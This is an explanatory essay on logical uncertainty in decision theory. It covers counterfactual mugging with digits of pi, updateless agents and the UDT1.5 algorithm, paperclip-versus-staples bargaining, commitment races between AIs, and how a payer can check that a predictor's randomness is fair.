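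Slepnev made a similar distinction in the 2012 discussion. He thought logical priors were very likely the right answer if decision theory is supposed to tell people what kind of AI to write. Dai was asking which decision theory he himself should follow, which Slepnev considered a much harder question. The person whom Omega asks for $100 today is in Dai's position, since nobody designed her for this problem.

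Modelling precommitment as writing a successor also assumes that the writer can judge a program that will know more than she does. This is not difficult if the successor simply pays, since she can read its code, but it is if the successor must handle every possible offer. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents preserve their own properties over time. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard faced obstacles from Löb's theorem. They sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

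Nesov had a different reason for doubting the first premise. He thought of updateless choice as coordination between versions of the agent in different outcomes. They have to choose one strategy together, so each sets aside whatever the others don't know. With a coin, they set aside how it landed. But every version can calculate a digit of pi, so in his view they may all use it, even if no earlier self could have calculated it when precommitting. This assumes that the version in the "odd" world would also find that the digit is even, and then it is hard to see what makes that world odd. Dai asked him whether he would let someone rewrite him while he still couldn't calculate the digit. Nesov changed his mind several times in the thread and finally wrote that he no longer knew how to decide such cases.

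The philosophers who wrote about binding disagree about the premise too. Arntzenius and colleagues defend agents who can't bind themselves, which counts against the premise, while Meacham's cohesive rule supports it. Whose initial probabilities that rule uses hardly matters for a fair coin, but it determines whether the agent should pay when the coin is a digit of pi. A human agent's first probabilities would leave the digit's parity open, so she should pay if the rule uses those. An ideal observer who knows all of mathematics would be certain that the digit is even, so an agent who follows the observer's probabilities should refuse.

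*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes *ex ante* from *ex post* optimality. A strategy is ex ante optimal if it is best given the agent's uncertainty when she chooses it, and ex post optimal if it in fact leaves her better off than the alternatives. If the digit is even, paying is ex ante optimal and refusing is ex post optimal. The first premise requires the agent to follow the ex ante choice even after the uncertainty has gone. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the poster agrees that following it is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value according to a prior. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can get stuck with a bad prior. For example, a writer who mistakenly gave "odd" a probability of half a per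 cent would write a successor that refuses, and a successor that kept her probabilities permanently could never correct the mistake.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* describes a harsher test. You are the last person in the universe, and you have to take one of two boxes. Omega put a bomb in the left box because it predicted that you would take the right one. If it had predicted left, that box would be empty. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. If you take the left box, you burn to death, while taking the right one only means doing some cleaning. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, because an agent who reliably takes it almost never finds a bomb there.

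Anyone who accepts the first premise without exceptions has to agree. They can reply that the case is too improbable to count against a good policy. That reply doesn't apply to the mugging, where the writer expects the bad case half the time, though the successor there loses only $100. The bomb is good evidence against the premise as a rule for every case, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should follow its writer's wishes when it would lose little by doing so.

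### Worlds where 2 + 2 = 5

Slepnev himself found it hard to accept that an agent should still care about impossible worlds. He asked whether, if logical probabilities are updateless, an agent that has calculated that 2 + 2 = 4 should keep accepting bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

Part of the absurdity comes from using 2 + 2 as the example, since hardly anyone writing a successor is uncertain about that sum. She wouldn't accept a bet on it or write a successor that pays because of it. Her successor pays only on bets about facts that were uncertain to *her*, although it may find those facts as easy as small sums. One participant in the earlier discussion suggested fixing the successor's uncertainty at the first moment when someone can make such a commitment, which for an AI is when its programmers write it. If they know the first digit of pi but not the millionth,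 their program can treat the first as known and the millionth as uncertain.

Two equally capable agents could give Omega different answers because one had a better-informed maker, which remains odd. A reader of the 2012 post found it inelegant to tie an agent's concerns to one arbitrary moment. The complaint is fair, but an agent's prior about physical coins also has to come from somewhere.

Nesov objected that a prior over mathematical statements is a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. A statement is part of the agent's description of the world, and he thought an agent can care only about what the statement describes. Mathematical statements describe structures, such as the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. An agent might reasonably give different weights to different structures. But the axioms of arithmetic settle every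 digit of pi, so the millionth digit is the same in every structure that satisfies them, and none of these structures has the false parity.

Nesov is right about the part of the post that describes a logical prior as a record of how much the agent's creator cares about each possibility. The successor argument doesn't need that description, though. The successor's writer cares only about real money. She gives "odd" a probability of one half because she can't rule it out, and she uses that probability to compare programs. The difficulty is justifying the successor's continued use of that probability after the calculation. One justification is that the successor is carrying out its writer's choice. Another is that it still cares about the odd case, but then Nesov's criticism applies.

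### Two failed attempts at a logical prior

Slepnev ended the 2012 post by asking what a formal logical prior could look like. He worked on the question with Paul Christiano and others at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in September 2013, and described the results in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. They wanted an agent that pays in Counterfactual Mugging with a digit of pi but calculates the digit before accepting a straight bet on it. The agent would therefore need to act on its creators' uncertainty about the digit when deciding whether to pay, but not when deciding whether to bet.

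The workshop participants first adapted a construction by Benja Fallenstein and Christiano that gives probabilities to consistent theories. It starts from an empty theory and considers every possible axiom in turn. If the theory neither proves nor refutes an axiom, the construction adds either the axiom or its negation at random. Once a theory contains the axioms of arithmetic, it settles every digit of pi, so the construction gives no weight to a false digit. The participants therefore required only that each theory have no *short* proof of a contradiction.

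The relaxed version can get stuck. Suppose "short" means under 1,000 lines. Adding an axiom might lead to a contradiction in 800 lines, and so might adding its negation. Joining the two proofs would show that the theory was already inconsistent, but the combined proof has about 1,600 lines, so the theory had passed the test. The construction now has no permitted next step. The participants considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but gave up on the idea because they couldn't see how to guarantee that these would settle instead of oscillating.

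In the second attempt, each theory's *quality* was the probability that it passes a small consistency check drawn at random from a long list, where each check has its own probability of being drawn. A consistent theory scores 1, and a theory that gets a remote digit wrong might score only slightly less. A statement's quality is that of the best theory containing it. Under the proposed definition of logical counterfactuals, B would be true if A were true whenever "A and B" has the same quality as A alone.

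This definition fails because it can give opposite answers. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. Adding either the statement that it is consistent or the statement that it isn't therefore produces a consistent theory of quality 1. By the definition, if the axioms of arithmetic were true, they would be both consistent and inconsistent. A predictor who has to decide whether an agent would have paid can't use a rule that may return both yes and no.

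### How UDT1.5 works

The workshop's third attempt relied on natural proofs tending to be shorter than spurious ones. A spurious proof about an action usually has to simulate the whole agent first, to show that it won't take the action. The method generates proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and throws out the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of "if X, then Y" is like an arrow from X to Y. The probability of Y given X is the share of arrows from X that end at Y, among the alternatives under consideration.

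For example, suppose each extra line halves the chance of generating a proof, and only the shortest proof of each conclusion counts. If it takes 10 lines to prove that an action pays $5 and 20 lines to prove that it pays nothing, the $5 payoff gets a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

This also works inside an inconsistent theory, such as arithmetic plus the false statement that the billionth digit of pi is even. Proofs that use the contradiction are very long, so they rarely turn up in the sample. Slepnev and Christiano could therefore put weights, which serve as the logical prior, on several theories, some of them inconsistent, and add up their arrows.

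The remaining problem was that an agent that gives equal weight to an "odd" theory and an "even" theory, and can only answer yes or no, will accept a straight bet without calculating the digit. The solution came from UDT2, which Dai had proposed on a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai was thinking about a Prisoner's Dilemma between two updateless agents, one of which has far more computing time than the other. The agent with more time is likely to simulate its opponent, find out what it does and then betray it. Dai suggested that an agent should choose which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. Slepnev adopted the choice of program and called the result UDT1.5, because he didn't want to use up a whole version number on something that might be wrong.

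The algorithm, A, works as follows:

1. It starts with a program U that describes the world, including A itself, and returns a value for how well things turn out. It also has a set of weighted theories.
2. It considers candidate programs B that it could run next.
3. For each B, it repeatedly picks a theory at random according to the weights and samples valid proofs in it. It keeps those that prove "if A runs B, then U returns *u*" for some value *u*.
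4. It takes the share of these proofs that give each value as that value's probability, and works out B's expected value.
5. It looks for the B with the highest expected value, runs it and returns whatever B returns.

If A has made observations, it passes them to B. A finite sample of proofs is enough to estimate the probabilities to any desired precision. These probabilities depend on the theories and the sampling rule, so A can sample longer without losing the ignorance its creators gave it.

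### Running it on the bet and the mugging

In the straight bet, half the weight is on arithmetic plus "the digit is odd" and half on arithmetic plus "the digit is even". One candidate program accepts the bet without calculating the digit. It wins $10,000 in the odd theory and loses $100 in the even theory, for an average of $4,950. Another candidate calculates the digit and accepts only if it is odd. The odd theory has a fairly short proof that this program finds an odd digit and wins, because the parity is an axiom of the theory and the program calculates the digit correctly. In the even theory, the program declines and gets nothing. Its average is $5,000, so A runs it. The program then calculates the actual digit and bets only if that digit is odd.

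In the mugging, the program that pays wins $10,000 in the odd theory and loses $100 in the even theory, while a program that calculates the digit and refuses if it is even gets nothing in either. Because A's creators gave weight to both theories, A runs the program that pays, however easily it could have calculated the digit. If they had put all the weight on ordinary arithmetic and the digit was even, every natural proof about paying would end in a loss of $100, and A would refuse.

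Slepnev claims that UDT1.5 solves both problems "given a suitable prior", but most of the difficulty is in choosing that prior. The notes don't specify which theories belong in it or how much weight each should have. The false theories must also be hard to detect as false, or UDT1.5 has the same trouble with easy digits as a predictor who compares proofs.

General-purpose priors don't give the agent the right kind of uncertainty about the digit either. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes trying a prior that favours sequences with short descriptions. A short program can produce all the digits of pi, but a sequence that agrees with pi for a million digits and then departs from it takes longer to describe. The prior therefore favours the true digit before the agent has calculated anything, so an agent who relied on it would have little reason to pay.

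The sampling rule can also undo the weights. UDT1.5 mixes the proofs from all the theories before it works out the shares, so a theory counts for more if its proofs about a program are shorter. In the even theory, a short proof shows that a paying program loses $100. In the odd theory, the proof must also establish what the predictor concludes about the program. Suppose this takes seven more lines, each of which halves the chance of generating the proof. The odd theory then counts for only 1/128 as much as the even one, and the estimated value of paying drops from $4,950 to about −$22, so A would refuse. Working out the shares within each theory before averaging them would remove this bias. Changing the weights could also compensate, but the right correction would differ between programs.

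The description of the world, U, has to include the predictor, so UDT1.5 doesn't settle how the predictor should work. If the predictor runs an exact copy, the best candidate is Dai's program, which pays only if the digit is odd, and A would run that instead. The notes also don't explain how A should search the endless list of possible programs or when to stop. UDT2 was meant to have the agent choose its own thinking time, but UDT1.5 leaves that out. When Dai reposted UDT2, he wrote that he wasn't very happy with it. Later proposals focus on how much an agent should calculate before it fixes its policy.

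## Bargaining between agents who gain under different values of a digit

The puzzle that led Slepnev to the successor argument, and a year later to UDT1.5, began as a bargaining problem in Wei Dai's 2012 post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In Counterfactual Mugging, a predictor rewards the agent for what it would have done. The post replaces that reward with something that a second agent, with its own goals, has to give up.

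### Paperclips and staples

You are a *paperclip maximizer*, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Omega tells you that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found that the digit is odd. It therefore made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and gave you control of it. If the digit had been even, it would have made a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and given control to a staples maximizer. You calculate the digit yourself and confirm that it is odd. The staples maximizer then asks you to hand over control. It argues that, before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whichever of you got control gave it to the other.

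Whoever gets control therefore receives a universe that suits the other's goal ten billion times better than its own. The table shows how many paperclips result, with odd and even at one half each for someone who hasn't calculated the digit:

| Paperclip maximizer, if in control | Staples maximizer, if in control | Digit odd | Digit even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Keeps it | 10^10 | 0 | ½ × 10^10 |
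| Hands it over | Hands it over | 0 | 10^20 | ½ × 10^20 |
| Keeps it | Hands it over | 10^10 | 10^20 | ½ × 10^20 + ½ × 10^10 |
| Hands it over | Keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before anyone knows the digit, a mutual exchange is worth an expected ½ × 10^20 paperclips and no exchange is worth ½ × 10^10. The paperclip maximizer does better with the exchange as long as it gives "even" a probability above about one in ten billion. Once it knows that the digit is odd, handing over control gets it nothing and keeping control gets it 10^10 paperclips.

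Dai saw a problem with either answer. If the staples maximizer is right, an agent should honour deals it would have made without knowledge it now has, and it is unclear how much knowledge it should disregard. Dai asked what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximizer is wrong, we still have to decide whether you should also have turned down the exchange before you knew the digit, when it looked much better than keeping what you got.

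Omega predicts nothing in this problem, so the problem seems to avoid the question of what a predictor computes about an impossible world. One participant in the discussion doubted that it does. To judge whether the offer is fair, the paperclip maximizer has to know what the staples maximizer would have done if the digit had been even, and that world is as impossible as the one Omega has to examine in the mugging. Dai answered that one can at least state his version of the problem without settling this question, because settling it is part of the solution. But an agent who has to decide still needs an answer, and the staples maximizer has an incentive to claim that it would have handed over control, since the digit is odd and it will never have to do so.

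Participants therefore assumed that the two agents choose in the same way, and one remarked that there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. A reader reasoned that if the agents share a decision procedure, the staples maximizer doesn't need to ask and Omega doesn't need to exist. A paperclip maximizer that controls a universe should then give it away on learning, even from astronomy, that the universe is better suited to staples. The reader found this counterintuitive. The proposed explanation was that no human could ever know that another human decides in exactly the same way, so our intuitions about such offers come from cases where trust would be a mistake.

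### What knowledge does to the bargain

Nesov first answered that the paperclip maximizer should keep control, in line with his view that coordinating agents may use any fact they can all calculate. If the two maximizers use the digit when they choose a joint plan, the plan will favour the world that exists. The staples maximizer has nothing of value to offer in that world, so the paperclip maximizer should "take the whole pie".

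Dai replied with the successor argument, applied here to a rival instead of Omega. Suppose that before you can calculate the digit, Omega offers to replace you with an agent that will later hand over control. An agent who intends to take the whole pie would accept, and so would choose to stop being that kind of agent. Dai noted that his first version of updateless decision theory would rewrite itself when given this offer, while UDT2 would hand over control without having to rewrite itself. He asked Nesov which decision theory would refuse the replacement, and what could justify the refusal.

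Nesov then described the problem as a lottery with a winner, who gets control, and a loser. The winner can give the loser 10^20 of what the loser wants by giving up 10^10 of what it wants itself. While neither knows who has won, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would most like to keep control if it wins and receive control if it loses, but both do far better if they agree that the winner will hand over control than if each would keep it. Once they know the digit, the winner can only choose between 10^10 and nothing, and the loser can't bargain at all. Nesov was bothered that learning the digit makes the game worth less whatever the digit turns out to be.

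He tried to recover the lost value by imagining four agents: the real winner and loser, and an impossible pair who live with an even digit and know they are impossible. He compared the impossible pair to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a theory in which one can still reason. The four would agree on a plan using only what they have in common, which excludes the digit and who won. Each would then use what it knows to carry out its own part. This leads back to the exchange.

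In a later comment, Nesov decided that there had been nothing to recover. He reasoned that only a loser could receive the 10^20, and only from a winner who didn't know it had won. Knowledge makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, so the loser's prize shrinks, which he no longer saw as a problem. He then edited the comment to say that he had changed his mind back. This returned him to his earlier position that he didn't know how to make such decisions. Dai had replied to that admission by saying he was in a similar state.

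Nesov's later comment seems correct as a description of what informed agents do. Nobody will insure a house that both sides know has burned down, although the owner and the insurer would both have welcomed a contract the day before. Information often prevents a bargain in this way without anyone being irrational. But an insurer who signed the day before still has to pay. The two maximizers signed nothing. Dai's two answers differ on whether an agent should act as though it had signed, and knowing the digit doesn't help settle that.

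Another participant challenged Nesov's willingness to keep the money, arguing that about half of all logical coins land each way, so an agent who may meet many Omegas does better by always cooperating. Nesov replied that this agent is solving a different problem. An algorithm that takes the whole pie gets every particular pie it is offered, even if it would be bad at dividing all possible pies at once. He thought the thought experiment should be stated as the larger problem if readers are meant to consider that one.

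A reader proposed a version of the larger problem in which the benefits are real. In a vast universe, many such games take place, and the roles are reversed in about half of them. A paperclip maximizer who hands over control can expect staple maximizers elsewhere to do the same, and so gains paperclips far away. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, formally models this kind of trade as a bargaining problem between agents who have different values and are unsure of each other's values or circumstances. The agents can't affect each other, but each one's cooperation is evidence that similar agents cooperate too.

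This may be a good reason to hand over control, but it doesn't come from the digit itself. The millionth digit of pi is odd everywhere, so a paperclip maximizer who plays Dai's exact game wins control wherever it is played. The roles reverse only where an Omega uses another digit or assigns the results the other way round. One participant therefore thought that the answer depends on how Omega picked the digit, and would cooperate if a quantum coin had chosen which digit of pi to use.

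### Two people building one AI

Dai wanted to connect the puzzle to an ordinary negotiation, in which two people building an AI together have to settle how much it will care about each one's goals. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve either of them. Much of this follows from what they already know, but they can't work it out. They could agree now on fixed weights and have the AI maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions, but Dai worried that those weights would probably look wrong later. Or they could give the AI both functions separately, along with a formal rule for bargaining, and let it set the weights once it knows more.

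Suppose an AI serves two people with different goals. Spending all its resources on one goal would yield 4 units of value, and spending them all on the other would yield 1. Neither person can yet work out whose goal is easier, and both think the chances are equal. If the AI gives the goals equal fixed weights, it spends everything on the easier one, so each person has an even chance of 4 or nothing, an average of 2. Now suppose the AI waits until it finds out whose goal is easier, and then applies the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. It splits the resources equally, so each person has an even chance of 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25.

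Both therefore expect to do better by settling the matter before they know whose goal is easy. Delay, rather than the bargaining rule, lowers each agent's expected gain by 0.75, because the same Nash solution also gives each of them 2 if they apply it to their *expected* gains beforehand. Myerson (1981) proved a general result about this timing effect in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. A rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities if it never picks an outcome that everyone could improve on and it satisfies a linearity condition, which roughly means that applying it before or after uncertainty is resolved gives the same result.

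This also makes Dai's worry about wrong weights less serious. Ann and Ben could write a contract that says what the AI should do for each thing it might discover, but if they agree on the probabilities, any such contract that they couldn't both improve on amounts to maximising some fixed weighted sum. If Ben's goal turns out to be the hard one and he gets nothing, he was unlucky, but the weights weren't a mistake. People who dislike such gambles can build that dislike into the utility functions they give the AI.

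Dai also raised the possibility that they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Suppose both already know that Ann's goal is the easy one. Pretending not to know this would give Ben nothing, whereas the Nash solution would give him 0.5, so he will refuse. More generally, if two results are both efficient, moving from one to the other makes somebody worse off, and that person has no reason to agree to ignore what they know. The staples maximizer asks for the same pretence, which would make the paperclip maximizer worse off.

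Fixed weights fail when the two people disagree about the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both, and shows that if they start with different beliefs, a fixed weighted sum is generally not Pareto-optimal, meaning some other design would look better to both. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives how the weights should change. The machine multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine then observes, so whoever predicted better counts for more, which the paper compares to settling a bet.

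Suppose Ann is 80 per cent sure that some remote digit of pi is even, Ben is 80 per cent sure that it is odd, and their goals start with equal weights. If the digit is even, Ann's goals end up with four times the weight of Ben's, and if it is odd, the reverse happens. Each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of coming out ahead, so both prefer this bet to staying equal. The AI has to carry out the bet even if it can calculate the digit instantly, so it acts on its makers' uncertainty when it has none of its own. However, the theory assumes that people have coherent beliefs in the ordinary sense, and two such people couldn't disagree about a digit of pi. Extending the theory to logical uncertainty requires a logical prior of the kind that Slepnev and Christiano were looking for.

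The same choice can arise within one person. A reader of Dai's post suggested that someone with conflicting values should perhaps keep the conflicting selves separate until more of the logical facts are known, rather than merge them into one set of weights now. The reply was that this is the safe default, since one shouldn't throw away information without knowing that it is irrelevant. The arithmetic for Ann and Ben favors merging, but it assumes that they have listed every possibility and given each a sensible probability, and people who are still discovering what they value have done neither.

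### Racing to commit

In Dai's puzzle, the two maximizers have little to bargain over beyond the exchange itself. If the paperclip maximizer could keep control when it wins and still receive control when it loses, it would add ½ × 10^10 paperclips to the average of ½ × 10^20 it gets from the exchange. It would be foolish to risk the deal for a gain of one part in ten billion. In most bargains, a tough negotiator stands to gain a larger share than that, and can try to get it by committing to a demand before the other side does.

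The economics paper *Preemption or Wait and See?* examines when committing early is worthwhile. Two parties must share a surplus of uncertain size, and each can commit to a demand in advance or wait until both know the size. If an early demand turns out to exceed the surplus, negotiations break down. When the uncertainty is small, committing early is still the better choice whatever the other party does. When it is large, the result depends on the details of the uncertainty and on how much the parties dislike risk.

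Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences are prone to a more dangerous version of this problem. He models it with the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. An agent that works out what its opponent will do before settling its own policy will adapt to what it finds, so it effectively lets the opponent move first, even if it acts earlier. Thinking about the opponent is therefore risky. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents who choose by consequences have a reason to do it early, when they have thought about very little.

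Suppose two agents can share $10. An agent that commits gets $9 if the other gives in, but if both commit, both get nothing. An agent that expects waiting to lead to an even split will commit if it thinks the other has more than a 5/9 chance of giving in. If it expects waiting to leave it with only $1, any chance above 1/9 is enough. If both agents reason this way, they will both commit and get nothing.

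In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto disputed some writers' expectation that superintelligent AIs would avoid such outcomes just by being updateless. Nothing guarantees that two updateless agents have compatible priors. Each may have fixed its policy believing that the other would probably give in, and neither revises its policy on learning otherwise, because it chose in advance not to. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would coordinate easily without falling into such races.

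The danger remains even when both sides mean well. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose Ann and Ben divide $100, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ann gets two thirds of her maximum of $100 and Ben gets two thirds of his maximum of $50, or about $67 and $33. If Ann follows the second rule and Ben the first, their demands add up to $117, and each considers the other a bully.

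Yudkowsky has replied that only agents who are in some sense acting like idiots would race. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and he considers $5 fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then averages slightly less than $5, so they gain nothing over making a fair demand, and demanding earlier doesn't help. With the $100, Ben accepts Ann's demand of $67 just under three quarters of the time, so she averages a little less than $50 and he averages about $25. Ann doesn't profit from demanding $67 under this rule, but she still demands it because she sincerely considers it fair, so about a quarter of the value is lost.

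The reply also assumes that the other side adjusts to Ben's policy. Soto objected that the other side might have its own policy, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own, and that both sides could have adopted their policies for equally good reasons. Yudkowsky granted that he had been describing what a solution should look like and had no way to derive one from first principles. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Kokotajlo expects agents who deserve to be called rational to cope, but isn't confident that the AIs people build will be that rational.

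Yudkowsky also replied to Soto that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem arises earlier, when the agent has to decide, before learning something, whether its later actions will depend on it. If they do, others may exploit this, and if they don't, the agent may be stuck with a bad plan. Which risk is worse depends on the agent's prior, so different agents will decide differently. One commenter concluded that updatelessness isn't really the issue, since it tells a single agent how to choose among its own plans, and that people should stop hoping a game with several players will reduce to that.

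A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents need not hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can refuse to look for as long as it likes. Each agent then states what share of a pie it will take. If the demands overlap, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share its own demand left over, plus half a per cent of the pie for every per cent by which its own final share falls short of its demand. When both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk. If the other demanded 51, the first would still keep 49, as much as it could have had by asking for less.

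These penalties are mild only when the two demands add up to barely more than 100 per cent. If both sides demand *d* per cent, where *d* is at least 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*d*. At 60 per cent they keep 20 each, and at two thirds they destroy the whole pie. The scheme therefore works for agents who already have similar ideas of a fair share, and Soto questions whether they will. Within days the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The argument does not rule out making an exception for opponents who turned themselves into something like a rock with an ultimatum without foreseeing that exception. An agent loses nothing by yielding to those opponents, but if agents reason this way, turning into a rock wins again. A commenter answered that refusing the rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become one, so agents who expect refusals will be less inclined to become rocks. The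 author thought this possible but was no longer certain that the races end fairly.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, addresses the worry that agents will commit before they have thought of everything relevant. Its agents stay updateless about ordinary evidence, but when they become aware of a possibility they had never considered, they revise their prior and reconsider their plans from there. This would help Ann and Ben if they disagreed because one of them had never heard of the other's fairness rule. It helps less against an opponent who can choose what to bring to their attention. One critic pointed out that the race would then continue, with agents competing to influence each other's awareness.

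The two maximizers could avoid all this if they could bind themselves before either knew the digit. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes AIs that commit to cooperate if and only if the other is committed to the same strategy, for instance by handing the task to subagents whose instructions others can audit. A paperclip maximizer bound this way would give up control if the digit were odd, knowing that its counterpart was bound to do so if it were even. But the same ability to commit would let each maximizer lock in a demand that the other has committed to refusing.

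## How verifiable randomness changes the deal

In both the successor argument and the exchange between the two maximizers, odd and even each have a probability of one half, because nobody who has to agree to the deal can calculate the digit beforehand. But the predictor can calculate it, and also chooses which digit to use. If it looks for an even digit before making an offer, it will ask everyone it approaches for money.

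### A question chosen for its answer

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* pointed out that an Omega who already knew the 10,000th digit could reliably extract money from payers. Nesov answered that Omega isn't trying to win. As in the original problem, it decides to run the game regardless of the outcome.

That is an extra assumption, and Omega's honesty doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Omega searches pi for an even digit, settles on the 10,000th, and sincerely resolves to reward payers if that digit is odd. It can truthfully tell everyone it meets about this resolution and never have to pay. Other readers asked who picked the position and who decided that Omega would ask for money if the digit was even. One of them would trust an Omega that rolled a die to choose among statements of which half are true, or one that made its offer before calculating the digit.

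The same gap weakens the argument, made in the debate over Wei Dai's bargaining puzzle, that an agent should pay because about half of all logical coins land each way. About half the known digits of pi are even, but that doesn't mean half the digits people are asked about are even. Physical coins have this problem too if Omega can foresee how they will land, since it could make offers only before tosses that will come up tails.

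In the 2012 discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one participant argued that a quantum coin makes the result independent of Omega's choices but a digit does not, so with a digit one can't ignore how Omega works. Someone suggested a world whose program has the millionth digit written into it. The participant replied that he would then need to know where the program came from, because if a second Omega wrote it, he would face the same problem.

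Another reply was that quantum physics has nothing to do with decision theory, since agents with limited computing power in a deterministic world also observe what looks very much like random noise. The participant accepted that cryptography might provide an equivalent guarantee in such a world, and called the quantum coin just a simple way to provably cut the link.

The discussion then turned to an Omega who rewards you if the 10^10th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and who chose these numbers because people have ten fingers. The participant said that if he could verify that this was the only reason, he would treat the reward as having a probability of 0.3, even if Omega had used the 10th decimal digit, which is 5 and easy to look up. In his view, a verifiably honest attempt at randomness removes the paradox because nobody can use it to pump money out of him. He concluded that he should keep paying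 even when the digit is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

### How much rigging a payer can tolerate

The participants didn't work out how suspicious an agent must be before paying becomes a bad policy, but one can calculate it from Nesov's stakes. Let *r* be the probability, before any request, that the predictor has rigged the question so that it will ask for money. If it hasn't, the two outcomes are equally likely. The policy of paying is then worth

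(1 − *r*) × $4,950 − *r* × $100,

which is positive as long as *r* is below 99/101, or about 98 per cent. An agent can be almost certain that Omega is cheating and still do better on average by paying.

This tolerance comes from the size of the reward. With a reward of *R* dollars, *r* must be below (*R* − 100)/(*R* + 100). If Omega offers $120 instead of $10,000, a fair game is worth only $10 and *r* must be below 1/11. The request is also evidence of rigging. An agent who starts with *r* at one half should raise it to two thirds once Omega asks, because a fair Omega would have asked only half the time. The formula already accounts for this update, so she should still use her original figure in it.

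A crooked predictor will also seek out people who pay, so an agent's policy affects how many crooked offers it receives. Suppose that for every fair Omega, *N* crooked ones approach each payer. An agent that pays them all gains an average of $4,950 − $100*N*, which is positive with 49 crooks but negative with 50. If the reward is $120, a single crook turns an average gain of $10 into a loss of $90.

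A record of earlier offers helps an agent judge whether Omega is fair. Suppose she starts out 99 per cent sure that Omega is always fair and assigns a 1 per cent probability to Omega always rigging the question. If each offer uses a new digit, every request for payment doubles the odds of rigging. With $120 at stake, four requests in a row bring the odds to 16 to 99, and she should refuse the fifth. With $10,000 at stake, she should keep paying until there have been thirteen in a row. An updateless agent can adopt this rule at the start, just as it can learn about the balls in Dai's urn. Someone who meets Omega only once has no such record and needs another way to check the draw.

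### Ways to check the draw

| Method | What the agent can check | What she must assume | Could a predictor with far more computing power defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position in pi | A draw picked the digit from an agreed range | Omega can't foresee or steer the draw, and about half the range is even | Not by computing digits |
| Coin that decides which parity counts | The toss came after the choice of digit | Omega can't foresee or steer the toss | Not by computing digits |
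| Fixed public rule | The rule really gives this digit | Nobody chose the rule for its result | Yes, by searching for a convenient rule |
| Commit-and-reveal | The revealed number matches the earlier commitment | Her own number is unpredictable, and whoever commits can't factor large numbers | Yes if Omega commits, no if it only guesses |
| Public beacon | The random value appeared after Omega fixed its offer | Depends on the beacon | Yes for some beacons, harder for a quantum one |

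The random position in pi that Nesov suggested works like a coin only if about half the digits in the range are even. Decimal places 32 to 36 of pi are 0, 2, 8, 8 and 4, so an Omega that drew fairly from these five would always ask for money. The agent therefore has to check the digits in the range as well as the fairness of the draw.

Tossing a coin to decide whether "even" or "odd" is the asking outcome, as the participant in the 2012 discussion suggested, requires less. A fair toss after the digit is chosen makes its parity the asking outcome half the time, whatever the digit is and however Omega chose it. The digit contributes nothing to the fairness, since replacing it with 0 would give the same odds.

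A fixed public rule needs no random event. Someone suggested in 2012 using whichever logical version of the game has the shortest description in the programming language Python. But many rules look natural. If Omega can choose among ten, each as likely to give an even digit as an odd one, the chance that at least one gives an even digit is 1,023/1,024.

Cryptographers have the same worry. *Bitcoin Beacon* (Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman, 2016) discusses SHA-256, a widely used function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, or *hash*. Its designers derived 2,304 bits of it from small prime numbers to avoid suspicion that they had chosen the bits for a hidden purpose. But they could have fixed these bits first and then chosen other constants to create a secret weakness. Taking the bits from a public source that had yet to produce them would have inspired more confidence.

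A rule may give uneven odds even if nobody chose it for its result. A comment under *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* suggests asking why Omega used one quantity rather than another, and assigning probabilities to the quantities it might have used. For example, if Omega uses the first digit of a huge tower of exponents, small digits are more likely than large ones. Under this pattern, called Benford's law, the first digit is odd about 61 per cent of the time.

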